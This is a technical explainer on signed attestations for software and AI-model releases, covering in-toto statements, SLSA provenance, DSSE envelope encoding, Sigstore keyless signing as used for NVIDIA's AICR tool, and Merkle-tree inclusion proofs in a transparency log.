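# Signed attestations for AI software releases: in-toto statements, DSSE envelopes and Sigstore keyless signing

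## What a signature on a software release can prove

In software security, an attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about a release, such as who built it, from which source code and on which machine. Producers publish attestations alongside their releases so that users, or more often their software, can check them before installing anything. The usual open tools are the in-toto statement, which gives the claim a standard format; the DSSE envelope, which holds the statement and its signature; and Sigstore, which lets the producer sign without a long-lived secret key. Engineers call any released file or set of files an artifact, a term that now covers AI models and the instructions that AI agents load as well as ordinary packages.

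All of this is built on the digital signature, which is much older. Microsoft announced a scheme for signing Windows programs in 1996, and Linux distributions such as Debian built signing into their package managers, as Kalu and Davis (2025) recount in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*.

### The path of an AI release

Suppose a small company releases a speech-recognition model in two parts, the weights (the numbers that training produced) and a Python package that runs the model. The developers keep the package's source code on GitHub. When they mark a new version, a CI workflow (an automated job on a build service such as GitHub Actions) fetches the code and its dependencies, runs the tests, builds an installable file and uploads it to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Someone copies the weights from the training cluster to Hugging Face, the main public hub for models.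 The user installs the package with one command, and it downloads the weights on first use.

Almost every step between producer and user gives an attacker an opening. The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework lists nine such points, with a known case for each. An intruder can change the source, as happened on PHP's own code server. A publisher can build from code that differs from the public repository. An attacker can compromise the build machine, as at SolarWinds, where an implant added malicious code during each build. After the build, someone with stolen credentials can upload a different file, as happened at Codecov, or a mirror can serve a substitute. The user can pick the wrong package because its name resembles the right one. Each dependency can be attacked at the same points.

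None of those cases involves model weights. In the speech-recognition example, the weights don't pass through a build service, so anyone who gets the upload token can replace them.

Kalu and Davis argue that securing the registry doesn't remove the need for signatures, though they concede that a signature can be redundant when a user downloads directly from a well-defended registry. Two parties are involved when a producer hands software directly to a user, three when a registry sits between them, and four when a mirror, company proxy or content-delivery network serves the copy. The registry's access controls and audit logs don't accompany a copy on a mirror or on a disk carried into an offline network. Registries also fail. Intruders breached RubyGems.org in 2013, and a server bug there in 2016 made it possible to replace certain uploaded files. Kalu and Davis offer a position paper without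 measurements, but the argument suits model weights well, and their examples of copies outside a registry's control include Hugging Face mirrors.

### Digests, keys, certificates and logs

A hash function computes a short, fixed-length output, called a digest, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A digest therefore identifies a file's exact bytes, but not who produced them. An attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the digest printed next to it.

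A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Deriving the public key from the private one is easy, but the reverse is infeasible with known methods on today's computers.

To sign an artifact digitally, the signer computes its digest *d* and uses the private key to produce the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *d*). Anyone who has the artifact can recompute *d* and run Verify(public key, *d*, *s*), which returns yes or no. The result is no if even one bit of the artifact has changed, or if a different private key made the signature.

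A public key is only a number. A certificate is a short signed document that ties the key to a name for a stated period. The name can be a company, an email address or a particular CI workflow.

A certificate authority is the organisation that checks the name and signs the certificate. The user's software then needs the keys of only a few authorities instead of one key for every developer. But an authority that makes a mistake, or an attacker who breaks into one, can issue a certificate in anybody's name.

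A transparency log, a public record that its operator can only add to, makes such mistakes visible. The operator regularly publishes a digest computed over all the entries, so deleting or rewriting an old entry would contradict a digest that other people have already saved. A company can search the log for signatures in its name that it never made, but somebody has to do the searching. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners about Sigstore. Log monitoring hardly came up, though one participant mentioned it as a burden.

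### Four claims

A green "verified" mark beside a download may lead a user to believe that the bytes are unchanged, that a named party signed them, that they came from a named source, and that they are safe to run. A signature supports some of these beliefs better than others.

A signature is best at proving that a file's bytes haven't changed since it was signed. An implant like the one used in the SolarWinds attack acts before there is a finished file to sign, so the signature covers the implant's output too. An unchanged file can also be out of date. Kalu and Davis list attacks in which a server hands out stale packages, and the signature on last year's vulnerable version still verifies.

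A valid signature shows that the signer had access to the private key, but not who the signer was. The name in the certificate identifies the signer only if the certificate authority did its checks and the key's owner kept control of it. The user also has to know which name to expect, because someone who publishes a malicious package under a lookalike name can sign it correctly with their own certificate. The verification procedure in Sigstore's *Overview* therefore includes comparing the name in the certificate with an expected identity, which has to come from somewhere else, such as the project's website or a rule written by the user's employer.

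A signature on a package file is no evidence of where the package was built or from what code. To provide that evidence, someone has to record the repository, the exact version of the code, the build service and the digest of the finished package, then sign the record. This kind of attestation is called provenance, and its worth depends on who signed it. If a developer signs it on a laptop, the user has to trust the developer, whereas if the build service generates and signs it where the developer's own scripts can't interfere, the user is relying on the service. SLSA uses the second arrangement. Specialists closely examine a small number of build platforms, and software then automatically checks those platforms' signatures on any number of artifacts.

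No signature shows that software is safe to run. SLSA does not cover code quality or producers who intentionally publish malicious software, and an artifact's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. A model trained on poisoned data can be hashed and signed like any other, and its signature will verify. A reviewer can sign a statement that they tested the model, which gives the user proof that a review took place, but the user still has to judge how good it was. Signing does provide accountability, because if a release turns out to be harmful, investigators can establish whose key or account signed it and look for anything else from the same signer.

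### Three meanings of "attestation"

The in-toto project describes its attestations as verifiable claims about any aspect of how a piece of software is produced. An attestation identifies the particular bytes it covers by their digest, so the claim applies to every copy of those bytes.

Hardware attestation, unlike in-toto attestation, is a processor's signed report of which software it has loaded, and it covers one machine at one time. For the speech-recognition company, an in-toto attestation could tie the published package to a version of the source code, while hardware attestation could give a customer evidence of what the company's server is running today.

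In legal and commercial use, "attestation" can also mean a vendor's written declaration that it complies with a set of rules, such as rules on secure development. A company officer signs it, and a customer's purchasing department files it. It is a promise about how the firm works, and it generally contains no digest linking it to a specific file.

### The trouble with long-lived keys

For most of the history of open source signing, developers used PGP, an encryption system from the 1990s. Each developer generated a key pair, guarded the private key for years and uploaded the public key to a key server, where users were supposed to find it.

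Guarding a key for years is a burden. Each Python release manager looks after several versions from first preview to end of life, usually as a volunteer, and *PEP 761* (Larson, 2024) says they had to protect their PGP keys for seven years or more. A developer who loses the key has to ask users to accept a new one, which is also what an impostor would ask. Theft is worse, because the thief can sign anything in the owner's name until users act to stop trusting the key. Chainguard's *Benefits of keyless software signing* cites an announcement by Android that stolen signing keys were being used on malware, though this is a single case and the company is arguing for keyless signing.

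Many of the PGP keys used to sign files on PyPI could not be meaningfully checked. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reported on an audit of about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys over three years. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public key servers. Nearly half of the rest failed for other reasons, such as having expired or never having been properly linked to an identity. Only 36% of the keys allowed a meaningful check. Even if all the signatures had been made with those keys, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures.

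Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, then compared PyPI with three other registries. These are their figures for 2023, for projects with at least five versions:

| Registry | What maintainers sign | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | image versions | 1.0% | 100% |
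| PyPI (Python) | package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | individual commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, and packages there are signed, but more than a quarter of the signatures don't verify. Docker Hub has a dedicated signing tool that won't upload a bad signature, so every signature there is valid, but hardly anyone signs. Requiring signatures therefore seems to get more packages signed, while dedicated tooling seems to ensure that the signatures are valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that the SolarWinds compromise had no discernible effect on signing rates. Problems with public keys accounted for over 99% of the failures on Maven Central and PyPI, and some maintainers had signed with keys that had already expired.

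The Hugging Face row matters most for AI. Only 296 of about two million commits carried a valid signature. A commit is a single recorded change, so even a valid signature attests only to that change, not to the whole set of model files. The hub also didn't share the signers' public keys, so downloaders had to trust its "verified" label. All these figures count signatures that could be verified, and the number of users who actually verified them is probably far smaller.

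The replacements arrived within a few years of one another. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) introduced a framework for signed records of the steps in a software supply chain. The same project produced the envelope. In August 2021, Aditya Sirish A Yelgundhalli announced the new signature format's name, Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), and its version 1.0 in a reply to Santiago's mailing-list thread *ITE-5 has been merged as draft*. *Sigstore* (Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias, 2022) described a system in which developers log in with an existing account, sign with a short-lived key and leave a public log entry. The system had recorded more than 2.2 million signatures by then, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2022) announced its general availability that October. When signatures returned to PyPI in 2024 as attestations, PyPI (2024) applied the lesson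 of the audit and refused any upload whose attestation didn't verify.

The Python developers accepted Larson's proposal to phase out PGP for the language's own releases and rely on Sigstore alone. Larson acknowledged that Sigstore depends more than PGP did on central services: its certificate authority, its log, and the companies, such as Google and GitHub, that confirm who is logging in. Larson argued that Python's development already relied on some of these services, and that the others had better resources for protecting keys than any individual release manager. The trade is reasonable, but because each key is used for only one signature, an attacker gains much more by taking over the account or CI workflow that can request a new key than by stealing a key.

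## How an attestation is written and wrapped

We will call the speech-recognition company's Python package Earshot. The build service has just produced the installable file for version 1.4.0 and must now record how it did so. Software normally generates this record, but it is ordinary JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and is short enough to write by hand.

An in-toto attestation has three main layers. The predicate holds the claim, the statement ties that claim to particular files, and the envelope carries the signature.

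### The statement

This is the complete statement for Earshot. The digests, the repository and the build service at ci.example are fictional.

```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "earshot-1.4.0-py3-none-any.whl",
    "digest": {
      "sha256": "9f2c4e71b05d8a36e1c7f4923a6b0d58c4e981275fd3a60b72e18c9d4b0fa635"
    }
  }],
  "predicateType": "https://slsa.dev/provenance/v1",
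  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "https://ci.example/python-package/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "https://github.com/example/earshot",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v1.4.0"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "git+https://github.com/example/earshot@refs/tags/v1.4.0",
        "digest": {
          "gitCommit": "3d81f0a7c25e96b408fa1d73e6b2495c7a10d8ef"
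        }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "https://ci.example/hosted"}
    }
  }
}
```

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires the fields `_type`, `subject` and `predicateType`. The value of `_type` identifies the version of the statement format, and a verifier written for version 1 should refuse anything else. Minor revisions leave the value alone. Version 1.1 of the framework widened the digest field to allow other kinds of permanent identifier, but in-toto kept `_type` at v1 because software that supports only cryptographic digests still complies.

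To check the subject, a verifier computes the SHA-256 digest of the downloaded file and looks for it in the list. Renaming the file doesn't affect the match. Names help when one build produces several files, because a consumer can require the entry for a particular one. A vulnerability scanner can omit the name, since its results apply to the same bytes under any name.

Only this comparison links the claim to the file. Without it, a valid attestation for one package would be accepted for any other. The Ruby library sigstore-ruby, which checks Sigstore signatures, had this fault before version 0.2.3. An inner function detected that the artifact's digest didn't match the subject, but the main routine ignored the error and reported success, according to Vulners' *sigstore-ruby verifier returns success for DSSE bundles with mismatched in-toto subject digest*.

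The `digest` field can hold several digests of one file, made with different hash functions. A match on any one is enough, provided the producer and consumer have agreed which functions are acceptable. That agreement matters because in-toto's Go library recognises the names of MD5 and SHA-1, and researchers have long been able to make two different files with the same digest under either function. If a verifier accepts MD5, a file with a matching MD5 digest passes even if its SHA-256 digest doesn't match.

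A verifier uses the `predicateType` field to determine how to read the predicate and whether it contains the kind of claim its policy requires. A scan report doesn't satisfy a policy that requires provenance, even if its signature is valid. The specification allows a producer to omit `predicate` when the type alone conveys the whole claim, but in-toto's Go library rejects a statement without a predicate, so including it is safer.

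Verifiers ignore fields they don't recognise, unless the rules for a particular predicate type require otherwise. This lets old software read new statements and vendors add their own fields. To keep this safe, in-toto's monotonic principle requires that ignoring a field, or a whole attestation, never turn a refusal into an acceptance. A policy that rejects Earshot if somebody has attested to a vulnerability breaks this rule, because an attacker can get the package accepted by withholding that attestation. A policy that accepts Earshot only if somebody has attested to a clean scan follows the rule, because withholding the attestation gets the package rejected.

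### Provenance in the predicate

Everything inside Earshot's predicate follows SLSA's provenance format, which separates the inputs to a build from the details of the run.

`builder.id` identifies the build platform, which SLSA defines to include the software, the hardware and the people who run the service. SLSA also intends it to determine the artifact's SLSA Build level, which grades how well a platform protects its builds. Anyone can type `ci.example` into a JSON file, so the verifier must accept only particular pairings of signer and builder. For example, it may accept GitHub's key on provenance for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build. A platform that offers several ways to run builds, some more secure than others, must give each its own identifier. GitHub Actions can run a job on GitHub's machines or on a customer's, and a consumer who trusts GitHub's machines may have no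 reason to trust the customer's.

`buildType` identifies the build template, which determines how the verifier should interpret the parameters. `externalParameters` holds whatever the build service's customer can set, which for Earshot is the repository and the release tag. The platform records these values accurately, but an attacker may have chosen them. If an attacker copies Earshot's repository, adds a password stealer and asks the same build service to build the copy, the provenance will be accurate and the signature valid. The verifier can catch the substitution only by comparing the recorded repository with the expected one.

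For the same reason, verifiers should reject any field they don't recognise inside `externalParameters`, although in-toto's general rule is to ignore unrecognised fields. An unfamiliar field could be an instruction to run an extra script. SLSA advises platforms to keep the parameters few and to move settings such as compiler flags into the source repository, where a check on the source covers them too. A verifier would find it almost impossible to check a list of shell commands that changes with every release.

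`resolvedDependencies` lists what the build fetched. For Earshot, it ties the tag to an exact commit, which is useful because a developer can move a tag to different code. A real build would also download libraries and tools, but SLSA requires the platform to list these only as far as it can, even at Build level 3, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the build didn't use something. The model weights wouldn't be listed, because they play no part in the build. The company couldn't add them to `subject` either, because that would identify them as products of this build.

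Earshot's statement leaves out several optional fields. One, `internalParameters`, records settings the platform chose, which a verifier needn't check because it already trusts the platform. Others record the run's start and finish times, its identifier and references to its logs, which mainly help investigators after something has gone wrong.

Under SLSA's verification guide, *Build*, the verifier first checks the signature, the subject's digest and the predicate type. It then looks up the signer and the builder in a list that its operator has configured. Finally, it compares the repository, build type and external parameters with the values expected for that package.

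A verifier can take those expected values from the first version of a package it sees and raise an alarm when a later version's provenance differs, but this doesn't protect a user whose first version was malicious. Alternatively, the producer can publish the expected values over a channel that an attacker can't alter alone. The Go programming language avoids most of the problem because a Go package's name is the location of its source repository. A PyPI name such as "earshot" doesn't identify a particular repository.

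### Other predicate types

Provenance is one of many predicate types. The in-toto maintainers vet a catalogue of them and take proposals for more, but a producer can define a new type without their approval. The OpenSSF's format for signing an AI model's files has its own predicate type.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product. Earshot's would list the Python libraries in the package, and when researchers find a flaw in one, a customer could search the list instead of taking the package apart. Legit Security's *SLSA Provenance Blog Series Part 1* includes SPDX, a widely used format for these lists, among the predicate types that in-toto recognises. The signature shows who compiled the list, but not that the list is complete.

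Scan results can use the same statement format with a different predicate. They go out of date faster than provenance because a clean scan means less once researchers discover a new flaw, while the record of how a file was built remains true. A policy that relies on scans therefore needs to check their dates.

A verification summary lets a user rely on another party's checks. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines a predicate that identifies the verifier, the time, the policy and the result. The predicate can also list the digests of the attestations that the verifier examined and count the artifact's dependencies at each SLSA Build level. A large company could have one internal service examine Earshot in full, then have thousands of machines check only the summary. The format also suits a producer that wants to keep its build pipeline confidential. However, users can no longer repeat the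 checks themselves, so a careless or dishonest verifier can approve any artifact.

SLSA is also drafting an attestation type for when an organisation admits an outside dependency. According to SLSA's *Dependency provenance*, it would record where the dependency came from, which platform admitted it and the results of checks on its integrity and publisher. AI packages tend to depend on many outside libraries, and build provenance may list them without showing whether anyone inspected them.

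### The envelope

So far Earshot's statement is only text that anyone could have written. in-toto's specification once included its own method for wrapping and signing statements. In May 2021 Santiago announced that the project was separating that method from the specification, to help adopters whose cryptographic requirements ruled it out. in-toto continued to recommend the format that became DSSE.

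A DSSE envelope is another small JSON object. Here it is for Earshot, with the long values cut short:

```json
{
  "payload": "eyJfdHlwZSI6Imh0...",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "signatures": [{
    "keyid": "ci-example-2026",
    "sig": "MEUCIQ..."
  }]
}
```

The payload is the statement encoded in Base64, which represents arbitrary bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols. The payload type identifies the kind of data in those bytes and, according to Google Cloud's documentation, has the value above for every in-toto statement.

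The build service doesn't sign this JSON object. It signs a string assembled from the type and the original, unencoded body, using a formula that DSSE (2024) calls the Pre-Authentication Encoding, or PAE:

```
PAE(type, body) = "DSSEv1" SP LEN(type) SP type SP LEN(body) SP body
```

SP is a single space, and LEN is a length in bytes, written as a decimal number without leading zeros. For example, the LEN of the type `application/vnd.in-toto+json` is `28`.

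For the body, take Earshot's statement on a single line with no spaces. The opening brace and `_type` occupy 43 bytes, `subject` 141, `predicateType` 49, and `predicate` with the final brace 400, counting the commas between them. That makes 633 bytes, so the string to sign begins like this:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 633 {"_type":"https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",...
```

Everything before the body is 43 bytes long, so the whole string is 676 bytes. The signature is *s* = Sign(private key, PAE(type, body)), and the build service puts it in the `sig` field. DSSE does not specify how the signer obtains the key.

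The lengths mark where the type ends and the body begins. If the two were simply joined, the type `text/a` with the body `bc` and the type `text/ab` with the body `c` would both produce `text/abc`, and one signature would be valid for both. PAE encodes them as `DSSEv1 6 text/a 2 bc` and `DSSEv1 7 text/ab 1 c`, which need different signatures.

Signing the type label along with the payload prevents one kind of message from being passed off as another. A company might use the same key to sign in-toto statements and instructions to its servers. Without a signed label, an attacker could present one as the other if both are JSON and share some field names. With DSSE, changing the label invalidates the signature. This protection depends on specific labels, so the specification advises against general ones such as `application/json`, which two programs could interpret differently.

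The GitHub Advisory Database's *@sigstore/core has DSSE payloadType type-binding failure* (2026) describes a bug in how Sigstore's JavaScript library converted the PAE string to bytes. The library kept only the lowest byte of each character, so *t* (character code 74 in hexadecimal) and *Ŵ* (174) both became 74. An attacker could replace every letter of the payload type with a different character that had the same lowest byte, and the signature would still verify. Version 3.2.1 fixed the bug.

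The bug was probably not very dangerous in practice. Different types written in plain English letters still produced different bytes, so an attacker could not turn one familiar type into another, only into a string of odd characters. Under DSSE, verifiers reject types they don't support, which would have stopped the altered message. The danger was greater for software that checked the subject's digest only when a message had in-toto's usual type and accepted messages of any other type.

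### Signing exact bytes

The same JSON data can be written as many different byte sequences. The indented version of Earshot's statement printed earlier is longer than the 633-byte version. A JSON parser reads identical fields from both, but a signature made over one fails verification against the other.

in-toto's older scheme dealt with this through canonicalization. The signer and the verifier each parsed the data, rewrote it in one agreed form and applied the signature to that. The verifier therefore had to run a parser on data from a possible attacker before it knew whether the signature was good. Both sides' software also had to agree on every detail, such as how to write numbers and accented letters, or what to do with a field that appears twice. In 2023 the security firm X41 audited in-toto's source code, and one finding on in-toto's issue list is that differences in JSON parsing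 can make one signature verify for different payloads. X41 classed the finding as informational, a mild rating, but a signature that fits two different messages has failed at its main job.

DSSE avoids the problem by signing the exact bytes the producer wrote. The verifier decodes the payload, checks the signature over those bytes and confirms that it supports the payload type before parsing the statement. The payload needs no canonical form and doesn't have to be JSON. However, reformatting the statement after signing invalidates the signature, and Base64 encoding means people must decode the payload to read it. The encoding also makes the payload a third longer, so Earshot's 633 bytes become 844 characters.

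An application can still lose this protection if it parses the envelope again after verification. The envelope is also JSON, and a malicious one might contain two fields named `payload`. If the signature checker reads the first and a different parser later reads the second, the application will act on bytes that nobody signed. DSSE therefore forbids parsing the envelope again after verification and requires that the application receive the same bytes that were verified.

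### Key hints and several signers

The `keyid` field helps a verifier with many trusted keys decide which to try first. It is outside the signed string, so anyone who handles the envelope can change it without invalidating the signature. Sigstore's *package dsse*, which defines the envelope for Sigstore's own tools, marks the field as an unauthenticated hint.

Software that treats the key identifier as evidence rather than a hint can miscount signers. Suppose a policy requires two signers and the verifier counts distinct key identifiers. One rogue developer could put the same signature in the envelope twice, once under their own identifier and once under a colleague's, and pass as two people. DSSE has the verifier count the distinct trusted public keys that verified a signature, so the two entries count as one.

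With that rule, several parties can sign one statement. The verifier holds *n* trusted public keys and accepts the envelope if signatures verify under at least *t* of them. Earshot's users might trust three maintainers and require signatures from any two, so *n* is 3 and *t* is 2. Each maintainer signs the same 676 bytes and can do so alone, on a different day from the others. Because no signature covers the list of signatures, an intermediary can delete an entry unnoticed. The verifier must therefore take *t* from the user's policy, not the envelope.

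A second signature adds assurance only if the signers work independently. If the maintainers' keys all sit in one CI account, an intruder who takes over the account can produce as many signatures as the policy requires. Parties attesting to different things should write separate statements. For example, the build service can sign the provenance and a scanning firm can sign its own report, with Earshot's digest in both statements to link them.

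### Why not raw signatures, JWS or COSE?

The simplest alternative is to sign the file's bytes directly, which produces a raw signature. DSSE's introduction calls raw signatures "too fragile" without elaborating, but the confusion between message types is reason enough to avoid them. A raw signature on the statement would cover its 633 bytes but nothing about how to interpret them. The statement's `_type` field gives some protection, but only after the recipient has decided to treat the bytes as JSON. A raw signature is still adequate when a program expects only one kind of file from a given key.

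JSON Web Signature (JWS), an internet standard that many login systems use, is a more serious alternative (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015). The signer writes a header, encodes the header and the payload separately in a form of Base64, joins the two with a full stop and signs the result. Because JWS also signs exact bytes, the objection to canonicalization does not apply to it.

DSSE's stated objection to JWS is that it has too many insecure implementations and features. The best-known failure involves the header, where a JWS message specifies its own signing algorithm. One permitted value is "none", meaning no signature, and some libraries accepted such messages as valid. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) calls this the most infamous problem caused by algorithm flexibility. A DSSE envelope has no field for the algorithm, because the signer and verifier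 agree on it beforehand.

A JWS library can avoid the flaw by accepting only algorithms that the programmer has listed, so this objection applies more to JWS libraries than to the design of JWS. Leaving the algorithm out also has a drawback. As Trail of Bits points out, software stays in use for decades, and today's algorithms may not be secure in ten years. With DSSE, some other part of the system has to manage the move to a new algorithm.

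The signed header is also JWS's best feature, because it has room for signed attributes, which are details specific to one signature. Notary, a project for signing container images, wanted room for these when it compared several formats in an undated draft. *[OLD] [Draft] Notary V2* notes that if a format has no place for them, the signer can put them in the payload, but then several people can no longer sign the same payload. DSSE has this limitation. If one of Earshot's maintainers wants their signature to expire in a year and another wants two, they can't both write their date into a shared statement. The Notary draft still counts the history of vulnerable implementations against JWS, as the DSSE project does.

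COSE offers a similar signed header in a compact binary format. Its signed bytes come from an array that begins with a fixed context string, as a comment in Firefox's source code on Searchfox shows. The array continues with the protected headers, any external data the application supplies, and the payload. Like `DSSEv1`, the context string stops a signature made for one purpose from passing for another. COSE also has unprotected headers, which the signature doesn't cover and the holder can fill in later.

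| | DSSE | JWS | COSE_Sign1 (COSE's single-signer form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual form | JSON envelope | text | binary |
| What the signature covers | payload type, payload and their lengths | header and payload | context string, protected headers, external data and payload |
| Where the message names the algorithm | nowhere, except as an unsigned hint | header | protected headers |
| Several signatures on one payload | yes | only in its JSON form | no |

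The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, chose COSE for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes services that record signed statements in a public log. Each service applies its own admission rules before recording a statement. It can read the issuer and subject in the protected header without interpreting the payload, which may be encrypted. After recording the statement, the service returns a receipt, which the issuer stores in the unprotected header so that adding it doesn't invalidate the original signature.

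DSSE's envelope has no equivalent, so a log has to open the payload and parse its format to identify what a DSSE message is about. COSE is the better fit for a service that accepts every kind of statement from every kind of company, and Microsoft uses it in the ledger where it records signatures on its own software. DSSE is better when the payload is an in-toto statement, because the statement already identifies its subject and the envelope gives programmers fewer ways to make mistakes.

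In-toto and SCITT use the word "subject" differently. An in-toto subject is a set of exact bytes, so Earshot 1.4.0 and 1.4.1 are different subjects. A SCITT subject is an identifier the issuer chooses, and the company could use "earshot" for every version to keep the package's whole history together. SCITT accepts any serializable statement that has a media type, so the company could put Earshot's 633-byte in-toto statement into a COSE envelope unchanged. The build service would have to sign again, because the DSSE signature covers a different string.

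## How Sigstore signs without a long-lived key

With DSSE, signers must supply their own key. With Sigstore, the signing software makes a new key pair for every signature and discards the private key soon afterwards. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, ties the key to an account or a CI workflow, and Rekor, its public log, records the signature. Cosign, a command-line program, creates and verifies signatures. Engineers call this keyless signing, although it does use a short-lived key. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) studies five ecosystems with this kind of design.

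NVIDIA uses this method to sign releases of AICR, a tool for setting up clusters of its AI chips. AICR takes a recipe, such as one for training on H100 chips in Amazon's cloud, and generates the files that deploy the software. Each release includes a command-line program and seven container images. The program's signature is the simplest to follow.

### From login to bundle

A release begins when a maintainer tags a version in AICR's GitHub repository. The tag starts the CI workflow in `on-tag.yaml`, which builds the program and then requests an OIDC token from GitHub. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is the protocol behind "log in with Google" buttons, and a token is a short signed message from an identity provider that identifies who is logging in. Here GitHub is the provider and the workflow logs in, so nobody types a password and the repository holds no signing key.

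*Life of a Sigstore signature* records the messages behind one signature that Newman and Salazar made with a Google account in 2022. The token they used was intended only for Sigstore and expired after 60 seconds. They still didn't publish it, because software often fails to check those limits.

Cosign then generates the key pair in memory. It never writes the private key to disk or sends it to Sigstore's servers. Cosign sends Fulcio the token, the public key and a signature proving that it holds the private key.

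Fulcio checks the token against GitHub's public key. If the token is valid, Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the new key to the workflow for ten minutes. It also records the certificate in a certificate transparency log, which is separate from Rekor, and puts the log's signed receipt into the certificate. Sigstore's *Security model* requires clients to distrust any certificate that isn't in that log.

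The certificate contains a good deal more than a name. NVIDIA's *Supply Chain Verification* prints part of one from AICR 0.21.1, with these fields among others:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | the workflow file `attest-images.yaml` in AICR's repository, at tag `v0.21.1` |
| Issuer | GitHub's token service for workflows |
| Repository | `NVIDIA/aicr` |
| Commit | a digest beginning `41bd4bb7` |
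| Machine | hosted by GitHub |
| Run | number 34368619680, third attempt |

This certificate is for a container image. The program's certificate has `on-tag.yaml` in its identity instead.

Cosign now signs the PAE string built from the provenance statement, whose subject is the program. It sends a digest of the signature to a timestamp authority, a service that returns a signed record of the time. Then it sends Rekor the signature, the certificate and the digest of the PAE string to log as an entry. Rekor receives neither the program nor the statement. It adds entries to the log in batches, so its reply takes a few seconds. The reply includes a proof that the entry is in the log.

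Finally, Cosign writes the envelope, certificate, timestamp, log entry and proof to a single file called a bundle. NVIDIA ships the bundle in the same archive as the program, so a user can verify the program without contacting Sigstore.

### The verifier's checks

The user gives Cosign the program, the bundle, and the issuer and identity to expect. The documentation of Sigstore's Python client and the source code of its Rust client on Docs.rs follow roughly this order:

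1. Check the timestamp authority's signature, which establishes when the signing took place.
2. Check that Fulcio issued the certificate and that the signing time falls within its ten minutes.
3. Check the certificate log's receipt.
4. Compare the issuer and identity in the certificate with the expected ones.
5. Check the proof that the entry is in Rekor, and Rekor's signature on the state of the log.
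6. Check the signature on the PAE string with the public key in the certificate.
7. Check that the Rekor entry has the same digest, signature and certificate as the bundle.

After that come the checks on the statement itself: its predicate type, and whether the program's digest matches the subject.

The certificate has expired by the time anyone downloads AICR. Sigstore's verifier requires a certificate that was valid at signing, whereas a web browser requires one that is valid now. Newman and Salazar's certificate was valid from 23:50 to midnight (UTC) on 20 October 2022, and Rekor recorded their signature in the first second of that period, so the verifier still accepts the signature years later.

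A thief who obtains the private key the next day can still sign with it, but no honest timestamp authority will date those signatures within those ten minutes. The timestamp must cover the signature for this protection to work. If it covered only the signed file, an attacker could have a malicious file timestamped during the ten minutes and sign it months later with a stolen key. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, the usual alternative is for the producer to use a certificate that lasts months or years and re-sign the same software from time to time.

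Sigstore advises end users to decide which Sigstore instance, identity provider and identities to trust. The choice of identities is easy to get wrong. With AICR, for example, if a user accepts `on-tag.yaml` at any tag, an old, vulnerable release will pass as the latest one because its signature will be accepted. NVIDIA's instructions therefore specify the exact tag.

NVIDIA signs the provenance of its container images in `attest-images.yaml`, a reusable workflow that the release workflow can call but can't alter. This isolation raises the images to SLSA Build level 3, while the program stays at level 2. But any repository on GitHub can call `attest-images.yaml`, and the identity in the certificate is the same for every caller, so the verifier must also check the certificate's repository field.

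Some verifiers can't check the repository recorded in the certificate. NVIDIA tested two tools that block unverified containers on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Kyverno admitted version 1.1.2 and refused it when the policy required a different repository. Sigstore's own Policy Controller admitted it under both policies, because the certificate isn't available to the part of the policy that would check the repository. To exploit this, an attacker would still have to get a malicious image into NVIDIA's section of the registry. Kyverno also skipped the check altogether when the image's address included a port number that didn't match the pattern in the policy.

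AICR can also sign and verify the deployment files it generates, but signing is optional. According to NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification*, `aicr verify` by default requires the highest trust level that the given set of files could reach, so that files left unsigned on purpose don't fail. An attacker could therefore change the files, recompute the checksums and delete the attestations, and the set would pass as "unverified". To catch this, a user has to explicitly require the level "verified".

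### Proving that an entry is in the log

Rekor could prove that it holds an entry by sending the whole log, but that would be far too large. It arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, in which each digest covers the two below it. Here is the tree for a log of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, with AICR's entry at number 5:

```
                        root
                /                  \
          [h0123]                   h4567
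          /     \                  /     \
       h01       h23            h45      [h67]
      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
    h0    h1  h2    h3      [h4]   h5  h6    h7
```

H is the hash function. Each *h* in the bottom row is the digest of one entry, and a digest such as h45 is H(h4, h5). The root covers all eight entries, and Rekor signs it together with the number of entries. This signed summary is called a checkpoint.

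The proof for entry 5 consists of the three digests in brackets. The verifier computes the rest:

```
h5    = H(entry 5)
h45   = H(h4, h5)
h4567 = H(h45, h67)
root  = H(h0123, h4567)
```

The entry's number determines the order of the two digests at each step. In binary, 5 is 101. Reading from the right, a 1 puts the digest from the proof on the left, and a 0 puts it on the right. If the final digest equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 5 is in the log. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't there, an attacker would have to find different data with the same digest.

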